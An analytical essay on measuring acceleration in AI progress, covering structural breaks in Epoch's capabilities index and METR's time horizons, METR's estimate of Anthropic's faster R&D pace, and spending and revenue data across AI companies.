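| Developer | First reasoning model | Release date | ECI | Previous best | Gain | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 129.1 | 7.6 | 37 |
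| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 133.1 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21 Jan 2025 | 136.2 | 135.2 | 1.0 | 41 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 141.8 | 134.3 | 7.5 | 125 |

Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, a pace that would explain about 2 points of Anthropic's gain and less than 1 point of the others'. Google's larger step came ten weeks later, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.4 points more than Flash Thinking. The intervals for single scores are several points wide, but steps of roughly 7 or 8 points at four companies are decent evidence of a jump.

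An average of these four developers would climb in stages from September 2024 to March 2025. A smoothly accelerating curve might fit that average well, although no company's progress accelerated smoothly. A regression with one shared break date would understate the jump, because on any given date some developers had made it and others had not. The analyst can instead count time from each developer's first reasoning model. This method is also biased, since a company may delay releasing that model until it clearly beats its previous one.

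### The bend in Epoch's index

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* searches for a break date in the best ECI score over time. For this analysis, Epoch extended the index back to December 2021, which gave 149 models and 17 record scores up to December 2025. Epoch then fitted a line that could bend at each of 5,000 candidate dates. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Refitting on resampled data gave a 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes of 1.3 to 3.1, and for the break date of March 2023 to August 2024.

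Epoch compared the bent line with a straight one using AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that penalise extra coefficients, and both favoured the bend. From the published AIC values we can work out that the straight line leaves about 1.7 times as much squared error. With 17 scores and three coefficients besides the date, Chow's statistic is

$$F=(1.72-1)\times14\approx10.$$

This is above the threshold of 6.8 that applies when the bend's location is searched for, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result is less secure than this comparison suggests, because the series has only 17 points and the errors in a running maximum aren't independent. The early scores are also imprecise. GPT-3.5's interval, for example, runs from 104 to 122.

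The estimated date of the break is five months before the first reasoning model, and its interval ends three weeks before that model. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because Epoch AI's method lets the trend line bend but not jump. In the September 2026 edition, Epoch AI fits separate lines to the records of reasoning and non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, these lines are at 137.3 and 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, which equals about nine months of progress at the older pace. The reasoning line is steeper and, if extended backwards, meets the other in February 2024. A single connected line would therefore bend in early 2024 even if the real change was a jump in September followed by faster progress.

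### Eight curves and four measures

A bent line can fit the data better than a straight one simply because the true path is curved, and Epoch AI's first analysis didn't test any smooth curves. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares eight candidate trends: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five curves that steepen smoothly. The mildest of the five accelerates only logarithmically, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

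Epoch fitted the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML. To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the early scores, predicted the later ones, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the forecast error over the following six months.

On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to reveal much of a break.

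Epoch also checked whether the result depended on the choice of data by repeating the analysis with the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with two daily versions of the record series. One daily version interpolates between records, so that a period with more frequent releases doesn't automatically look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in every case.

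The three measures that show acceleration are not fully independent evidence. They cover many of the same models, and the mathematics index and the ECI both include FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME. All three also lean toward programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

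The forecasting test is good evidence that the pace changed, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could have predicted the change. For the ECI, the test starts in June 2024, when there were no reasoning models to fit a line to. Epoch separated reasoning models from other models after seeing the whole period.

The present shape of the trend also remains uncertain. Several accelerating curves came close to the best fit on each measure, and Epoch concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reached a similar result for time horizons. The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters again for METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump, while the unreleased ones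 point to a steeper slope.

### METR's three doubling times

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. However, a check without the shortest tasks put the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025. Ten months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave doubling times that depend heavily on the first year of data. The horizon after a time $t$ is

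$$h(t)=h_0\,2^{t/d},$$

where $d$ is the doubling time. The last column of the table starts from the 320 minutes that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Data used | Doubling time in days | Growth in a year | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 17-fold | 93 hours |

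The three forecasts use the same starting point and the same formula, yet the highest is almost five times the lowest. METR's interval for the starting value, 170 to 729 minutes, adds uncertainty of roughly a factor of two in either direction.

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in METR's task suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. For data since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days with the old suite and 131 with the new one. For data since 2024, switching to the new suite shortens the doubling time from 109 days to 89 and raises the one-year forecast from 49 hours to 93.

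Even the 196.5-day estimate mixes the two suites, because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 and kept their old estimates. The safest evidence of acceleration is therefore a comparison within one suite. On the old suite alone, the doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019 and 109 days when measured from 2024, so the new tasks can't fully explain the acceleration.

METR corrected another error in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty that made the curve relating success to task length too flat. Strong models succeed on most tasks in the suite, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and overestimates their horizons. It underestimates the horizons of weak models, so the error exaggerated growth. According to METR, the correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If that reduction applied in full to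 the last model of a two-year series and not at all to the first, an 89-day doubling time would become about 92 days. The forecast level would change more, because lowering the starting value from 320 to 256 minutes cuts all three one-year forecasts by a fifth.

### Near the end of the scale

The models that could show which doubling time is right are also the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. The three doubling times predict horizons of about 7, 8 and 9 hours for it, and METR estimated 12. That estimate favours the fastest trend, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which contains all three predictions. The upper limit is uncertain because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate from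 14.5 hours, its value before the March correction, to 8 or 20.

Estimates of recent growth also depend on the statistical model and the choice of tasks. METR refitted the data after counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This could only raise Opus 4.6's success rate on those tasks, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the public tasks reduced the horizon to just over 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on five public research tasks. Most of these changes had less effect on earlier models, so applying them to all models would lower the estimate of recent growth.

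Shallow curves also affect the 80% horizon, but in the opposite direction from the 50% horizon. In a discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, a post that argued for tenfold growth a year, one reader observed that the 80% horizons seem to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly with reasoning models and return to roughly their old slope after o3. That would be a jump rather than a lasting change of pace. But METR's alternative curves raise recent 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, so the disagreement between the 50% and 80% series may come partly from the shape of the fitted curve.

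None of the one-year forecasts is easy to check. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Forecasts of 19, 37 and 93 hours all exceed that limit. The ECI has no such ceiling, but Epoch AI also changes how it measures capability. Its *Our latest work* records that the index moved to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026.

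### How far back to look

After a structural break, including older data biases the estimated slope toward the earlier pace, while using only newer data makes the estimate noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR's trend is clear over several years but not over short periods. Even the intervals around the estimates for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were released 15 months apart, overlap substantially.

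M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann studied this trade-off in 2007 and showed that the best window can include data from before the break. In an invented example, a developer has quarterly scores with independent errors of 2 points, and the slope of their trend rose to 15 points a year exactly one year ago. Five scores follow the new trend, including the one at the break. The table gives the typical error of the estimated slope (the square root of the sum of its squared bias and variance) for two sizes of break.

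| Scores used | Error from noise alone | Typical error if the slope was 8 | Typical error if the slope was 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Last 6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Last 7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Last 9 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Last 13 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Average of the five slopes | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

If the break was large, the best window starts only one quarter before it. If the break was small, even a three-year window with two years of pre-break scores gives a better estimate of the new slope than the post-break scores alone. The forecaster doesn't know which case applies, because the size of the break is as uncertain as the new slope.

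Pesaran and Timmermann proposed two ways around this. One is to hold back the most recent scores, forecast them from windows of different lengths, and use the window that forecasts them best. This works only if several scores have arrived since the break. The other is to average the forecasts from all the windows, equally or with more weight on those that forecast the held-back scores well. In the example, the equally weighted average is close to the best window when the break is large and better than any single window when it is small. This average doesn't require a break date, and it gives recent scores more influence because they are in every window.

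Averaging the growth rates from METR's three doubling times with equal weight gives a factor of 7.6 a year and a forecast of about 40 hours. The result still depends on which windows the analyst includes. Adding two more windows that start in 2024 or later would raise the average considerably.

### Breaks that lie ahead

No estimator can find a break that hasn't happened. The slope after a future break hasn't affected any existing score, so every value for it fits the data equally well. A forecaster can assume how often breaks occur and how large they are, and widen the forecast interval accordingly.

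Suppose changes of slope arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, average zero and have a standard deviation of $s$. A change that occurs $u$ years before the forecast date moves the score by $u$ times its size. Adding up over a horizon of $H$ years, the extra variance is

$$\lambda s^2\int_0^H u^2\,du=\frac{\lambda s^2H^3}{3}.$$

With one break every four years on average and $s=6$ points a year, breaks add error with a standard deviation of 1.7 points to a one-year forecast, 4.9 to a two-year forecast and 9.0 to a three-year forecast. This error is small for the next few releases, but breaks soon become the largest source of forecast error after that.

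The break rate $\lambda$ is the weak point, because one break in four years of ECI data is compatible with anything from one break every 160 years to 1.4 a year. In 2006, Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Timmermann suggested treating the slopes of successive periods as draws from one distribution. This is partial pooling with periods in place of developers, and two periods give even less information about the spread than five developers do. For AI, $\lambda$ and $s$ therefore have to come largely from judgement or from other technologies.

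A forecaster with a specific reason to expect a change can add it as a scenario. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which can't continue at that pace once it takes a large share of compute spending. It predicts that doubling times will return from about 3.5 months to 7 in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, so a temporary change in slope would permanently raise the level of the trend. The post also considers the opposite case, in which AI systems speed up research and growth accelerates further.

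A forecaster can limit the damage from a break by starting each forecast from the latest score instead of from the fitted line. After a jump of 5 points, a line fitted mostly to older scores stays too low for many releases, while a forecast that starts from the latest score includes the jump immediately. But it also includes all of that score's measurement error, which can be more than a factor of two for a model near the top of METR's suite.

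## One developer's trend against the industry's: METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a change of slope at a single company. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and concluded that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The estimate from Anthropic's own models is 1.9 times the earlier pace, but falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

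### A ratio of two slopes

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, thinks it probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks. Anthropic can also score models that nobody outside the company can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists an unreleased model from 2022 and three models that finished training between July and October 2026, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

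The break date is October 2025. If a line has slope $b$ before the break and $b+d$ after it, the acceleration is

$$\frac{b+d}{b}=1+\frac{d}{b}.$$

METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier fitted a line to eight of its record-setting models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and found a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. If we take that as the old pace, the new pace is 25.8 points a year, with an interval from 20 to 38.

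The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, partly because the old slope, in the denominator, is uncertain. If the old slope has a standard error of 1.4 points a year and the new one 2.2, the relative errors are 10% and 9%, and the interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 2.5. More precise scores for Anthropic's older models would therefore improve the estimate about as much as more precise scores for its newest ones.

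METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that almost every version gave a figure of around two. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3, a range that extends lower than its confidence interval.

### Where to put the break

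Anthropic itself had shown how much the break date matters by trying three dates in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical document published with the model). The table gives the slopes in points a year, using figures that hugobowne took from the system card in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
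| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The last row depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, the only later record-setter at the time. By Todd's count, it came 2.2 months after the previous record. If the two scores had independent errors of 2 points each, the slope between them would have a standard error of 15 points a year. According to the card, few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well.

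METR's date almost coincides with the release of Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. Claude became able to write code unaided for hours at about that time, which is a reason for the date apart from the scores. But Anthropic had published these slopes before METR began its work, so METR chose the date knowing the data. A confidence interval that takes the date as given is therefore too narrow, for the same reason that searching for a break requires a stricter test.

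### A jump at Mythos

Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later but scored only 1.0 point above the line, within the line's margin of error. A slope fitted only to record-setting models excludes Opus 4.7 because it didn't beat Mythos Preview. Its score is still informative, because if better methods had doubled Anthropic's pace by then, Opus 4.7 would probably have benefited too.

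The philosopher Toby Ord's explanation, which fits both scores, is that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Rodriguez reports that Ord's estimate of the acceleration is only about 1.4 after allowing for such a jump. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. After a year at 1.9 times the old pace, a model would be 12.2 points above the old line. If 5.8 of those points came from a single jump, the remaining 6.4 correspond to an acceleration of about 1.5.

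METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, but this does not quite rule out Ord's explanation, because compute can follow a steady trend on average and still arrive in large steps. If the break date falls shortly before one of those steps, the slope after it looks steep. Starting from the same latest score, Ord's explanation implies a gain of about 19 points over the next year, while METR's implies about 26.

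Evidence from the newest models supports METR's version. Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, as thezvi notes, and one of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to including new models that Anthropic hasn't released.

The move from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, though. One year after the break, the two lines are 2.7 points apart, which is less than the uncertainty in Epoch's score for Claude Fable 5 alone. Three high-scoring models are stronger evidence than one, but they are scored on the same tests, so their scores may share an error.

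Unreleased models also need dates comparable with those of released ones. Suppose an analyst dates older models by release and the newest by the end of training, and release usually follows training by two months. A developer with a constant pace would then seem to have made 14 months of progress in the year after the break, an apparent acceleration by a factor of 1.17.

### Anthropic's past against everyone's

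METR offers two readings of the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Suppose a developer improves by 16 points a year throughout, but its scores around October 2025 are 3 points too low. Its measured pace from March 2024 to October 2025 is then 14.1 points a year. If the scores are accurate again a year later, the measured gain for that year is 19 points. The ratio of the second pace to the first is 1.35, even though the developer never sped up.

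The other reading is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. If such tuning inflated rivals' scores in 2025, including those models would make the industry's earlier progress look too fast, and so its later acceleration too small. On this reading, the 1.9 from Anthropic's models alone is the better estimate.

Rodriguez describes the first reading as Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and Epoch's public scores support that description. In an early edition of the ECI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.1 points behind GPT-5. In the July 2026 edition, Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Narrowing the gap that much in about eight months meant gaining on the leader by about 10 points a year. That is most of the 12 points a year that METR's estimate adds to Anthropic's old pace, although AECI and ECI points may differ in size.

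A company that is behind can progress by adopting methods its rivals have already shown to work, but that source of progress runs out when it reaches the front, so catch-up growth is a poor basis for extrapolation. Anthropic, for example, started late with reasoning models. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, so the industry was already moving faster during much of the period METR uses as Anthropic's baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

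Others can check part of this with public data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but, according to Rodriguez, was convinced by it. However, public data contain neither Anthropic's three newest models nor any unreleased models from its rivals. A comparison across developers that includes unreleased models from Anthropic but not from its rivals gives Anthropic a head start of several months.

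### Developer slopes with their own breaks

A multilevel model could estimate the developer's change and the industry's change together:

$$y_{ij}=a_j+b_jt_{ij}+c_jM_{ij}+d_j(t_{ij}-T_j)_++e_{ij},\qquad d_j=d+r_j.$$

The term $(t_{ij}-T_j)_+$ is the time since developer $j$'s break, or zero before it. The variable $M_{ij}$ is 1 from the developer's first unusually large training run onward, so $c_j$ captures a jump of the kind Ord proposes. The term $d$ is the average change of slope across developers, and $r_j$ is how far developer $j$ departs from that average. Of METR's two figures, the 1.9 describes Anthropic's $b_j$ and $d_j$, while the one for all developers mixes their changes of slope with differences in their levels.

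Partial pooling would then move Anthropic's change of slope toward the industry's. Anthropic's estimated change is 12.2 points a year, with a standard error of 4.5 inferred from METR's interval. If the average developer sped up by 4 points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 between developers, the weight on Anthropic's own estimate would be $16/(16+20)=0.44$, its pooled change would be 7.6 points a year, and the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. With a standard deviation of 8, the acceleration would be 1.75. Five companies are too few to tell whether the standard deviation is 4 or 8.

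The jump is also hard to separate from the slope. Most of the evidence about $c_j$ comes from the scores just before and after the large run, and Anthropic has had few such runs. Giving every developer its own break date adds another unknown to each series. Letting the dates vary around a common one would help only if developers sped up for a shared reason.

No version of the statistical model could distinguish between METR's two readings from the scores alone, because a benchmark score reflects both an AI model's general capability and whatever its developer gained by tuning to the tests. Suppose that in 2025 a rival's model scored 4 points higher than Anthropic's. The scores would be the same whether the rival's model was 4 points more capable or was equally capable and gained 4 more points from tuning.

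New measurements could distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic could retest its 2024 and 2025 models with current tools and prompts. If their scores rose, the original scores had understated the models' capabilities. To check for tuning, an evaluator could give every developer's models a private set of new tests. If the rivals' models fell short of the scores expected from the ECI and Claude models did not, the rivals had tuned more to the existing tests than Anthropic had.

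### From faster progress to a cause

The slopes show when scores rose faster, but not why. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and calls this figure substantially uncertain. If the figure is right and the current pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI use accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic's pace without it would be about 1.18 times the old one. If the current pace is really only 1.4 times the old one, the pace without AI would be 1.08 times the old one.

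METR reached this guess partly by elimination. Besides faster growth in training compute, it considered explanations such as a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. According to Rodriguez, these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

This is hard to reconcile with a trend that has a single break. If the pace has stayed at 1.9 since October 2025 while AI's contribution grew from a small share to 80%, the other causes must have faded at just the rate needed to offset that growth. It seems more likely that the pace changed within that year, but a fit with one constant slope after the break would not show the change.

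Anthropic's automation data are also more consistent with AI assisting researchers than with AI working autonomously. The share of research work that Claude leads was close to zero in early 2026, months after the acceleration began, and reached about a quarter in August. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people and not yet by working alone.

Employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't carry over to the whole company. Suppose that half of the time a project takes is work that AI makes 12 times as fast and the other half is waiting for experiments. The project then finishes only

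$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/12}=1.85$$

times as fast. The polls and the doubling are therefore compatible, but so are many other combinations.

According to the technology writer Ramez Naam, outside economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much came from AI. This need not contradict METR. It ruled out only faster growth in training compute, but spending also pays for staff, data and experiments. A regression on Anthropic's own history could not separate the effects of these inputs, because most of them rose over the same two years as the company's use of AI.

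### The redacted evidence

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removal, and it warns that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

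The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. They are only the part of the analysis that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Ord's adjustment refutes METR, but it doesn't make the estimate of 1.9 more precise. A forecaster can treat METR's judgement, with its range from 1.3 to 3, as well-informed expert opinion. It would be a mistake to combine that opinion with the AECI interval as though the two were independent, since METR had already taken the AECI into account.

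thezvi observes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that they simply confirmed a prior belief. They did not all agree, however. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the doubling as the view of most of the staff who worked on the assessment.

The exact ratio matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document called an overall factor above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's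 early warning threshold. If the 1.97 figure is as uncertain as METR's later estimate, it can't be distinguished from 2, and small choices in the analysis will decide the outcome of any rule that depends on the difference.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", but it does not seem to have appeared yet. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market launch that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

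### Slower growth in real work

Naam objected in November 2026 that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He used data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their own staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the systems could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's allowance for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

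Part of this gap comes from who is timed. Naam notes that experts in a field may be up to ten times as fast as the people whose times the benchmark uses, which would leave a three- or fourfold gap. But a constant gap wouldn't affect the trend.

Naam's claim about growth is therefore more relevant to METR's estimate. He finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If the same is true at Anthropic, a doubling of its pace on the AECI could mean a much smaller gain in useful work. But Naam's data cover only four months, all after October 2025, so they can show that real-work growth is slow, but not whether it is faster or slower than before the break. Staff may also give better models harder assignments, which would hold down the measured success rate.

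METR shares some of this concern. It warns, according to Scripps News, that the acceleration may be limited to "well-specified tasks", which a computer or a language model can grade, and may not extend to messier work. But METR also says it could have underestimated the change. Its list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, includes signs that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Mathematics may be an example. According to Rodriguez, METR observed that growth in math test scores has not sped up much, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

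A direct test would need Anthropic's success rates on its staff's own tasks, broken down by task length and month, from well before October 2025. Naam criticises the company for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

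## Spending on compute, revenue and adoption across companies and countries

Naam's comparison with real assignments does not show whether faster progress on tests leads people to use AI more. Spending, sales and firm surveys measure use more directly. Some of these series also suit panel methods better than test scores from model releases do, because companies and statistical offices publish them on a fixed schedule.

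### Four companies, every quarter

Capital spending by Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft comes closest to the data that panel methods need. All four companies report it in dollars for the same quarters, and auditors check the annual totals. Meta was the last to go public, in 2012, so the balanced panel has more than 200 quarterly observations.

The table gives recent figures in billions of dollars. The quarterly figures are from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The nine-month figures come from *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, and the companies' plans come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

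| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | First nine months | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | 175.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | over 50 | 132 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 106 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 35 | 83.1 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 207 | 496.7 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The quarterly total was 113 billion a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of about 14 months. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Microsoft's spending rose by about 30%, so the other three companies together must have slightly more than doubled theirs.

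Even audited series use different definitions. Fitzgerald counts over 515 billion for the same nine months. The totals probably differ because some include leased equipment and others only purchases. An analyst should use the same definition for every quarter.

A bigger problem is that the companies don't report AI spending separately. Amazon's total, for example, also includes warehouses. Suppose a company spends a steady 20 billion a quarter on other things while its quarterly AI spending rises from 15 to 55 billion over a year. Its AI spending has grown 3.7-fold, but its total only 2.1-fold. Taking logarithms and giving each company its own constant doesn't correct this, because that only removes a constant multiple, and the other spending is a constant amount.

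Estimates of computing clusters by owner are closer to the quantity a forecaster wants. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues catalogued about 500 clusters and found that the performance of the largest had doubled every nine months, but they estimated that their list covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. Outsiders learn of clusters from announcements, permits and satellite images, so a new entry may reflect better detection rather than new chips. The owner is also often not the user. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Amazon and Google, so a panel by owner would attribute growth in Anthropic's compute to those two companies.

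User counts are the least comparable. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a weekly total of about 1.2 billion. Alphabet says Gemini has a billion users, but a product's monthly count would be larger than its weekly count. User counts also don't measure how much each person uses AI. Google's models now process almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year ago.

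### Run rates and filed revenue

For most of their history, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed revenue mainly as a *run rate*, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. These figures came out irregularly, often through unnamed sources, and they can be badly wrong. In September 2026, press reports put OpenAI's run rate near 70 billion dollars. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at 50 billion. *From Bad To Worse* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) attributes the gap to sales that partners had counted in full.

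Data on Anthropic are now much better because it had to publish its accounts before listing its shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* reports from the filing that revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025, so it grew 9.4-fold and then 11.9-fold. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and must now file accounts every quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so its figures still come mostly from leaks.

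The two companies also count sales differently. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. In a regression on log revenue, each developer's intercept accounts for this difference only if the fraction of sales made through partners stays the same. For example, suppose a developer counts 20% of partner sales, and its total sales double from 100 to 200 while the fraction made through partners rises from 50% to 70%. Its reported revenue would grow from 60 to 88, or about 1.5-fold instead of twofold.

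### A total that speeds up by itself

The growth rate of developers' combined revenue can rise even when each developer's growth rate is constant. In the example below, two developers start with revenues of $6 billion and $1 billion, which grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold per year, respectively.

| Year | First developer | Second developer | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | – |
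| 1 | 21 | 10 | 31 | 4.4-fold |
| 2 | 73.5 | 100 | 173.5 | 5.6-fold |
| 3 | 257 | 1,000 | 1,257 | 7.2-fold |

The total's growth factor is an average of the developers' growth factors $g_j$, weighted by their shares $s_j$ of revenue at the start of the year:

$$G=\sum_j s_jg_j.$$

In the first year it is $\tfrac{6}{7}\times3.5+\tfrac{1}{7}\times10=4.4$. The faster developer's share then rises from 14% to 32% and 58%, which pulls the average toward 10. In continuous time, with growth rates $r_j$ and a share-weighted average rate $r$, the effect has an exact size:

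$$\frac{dr}{dt}=\sum_j s_j(r_j-r)^2.$$

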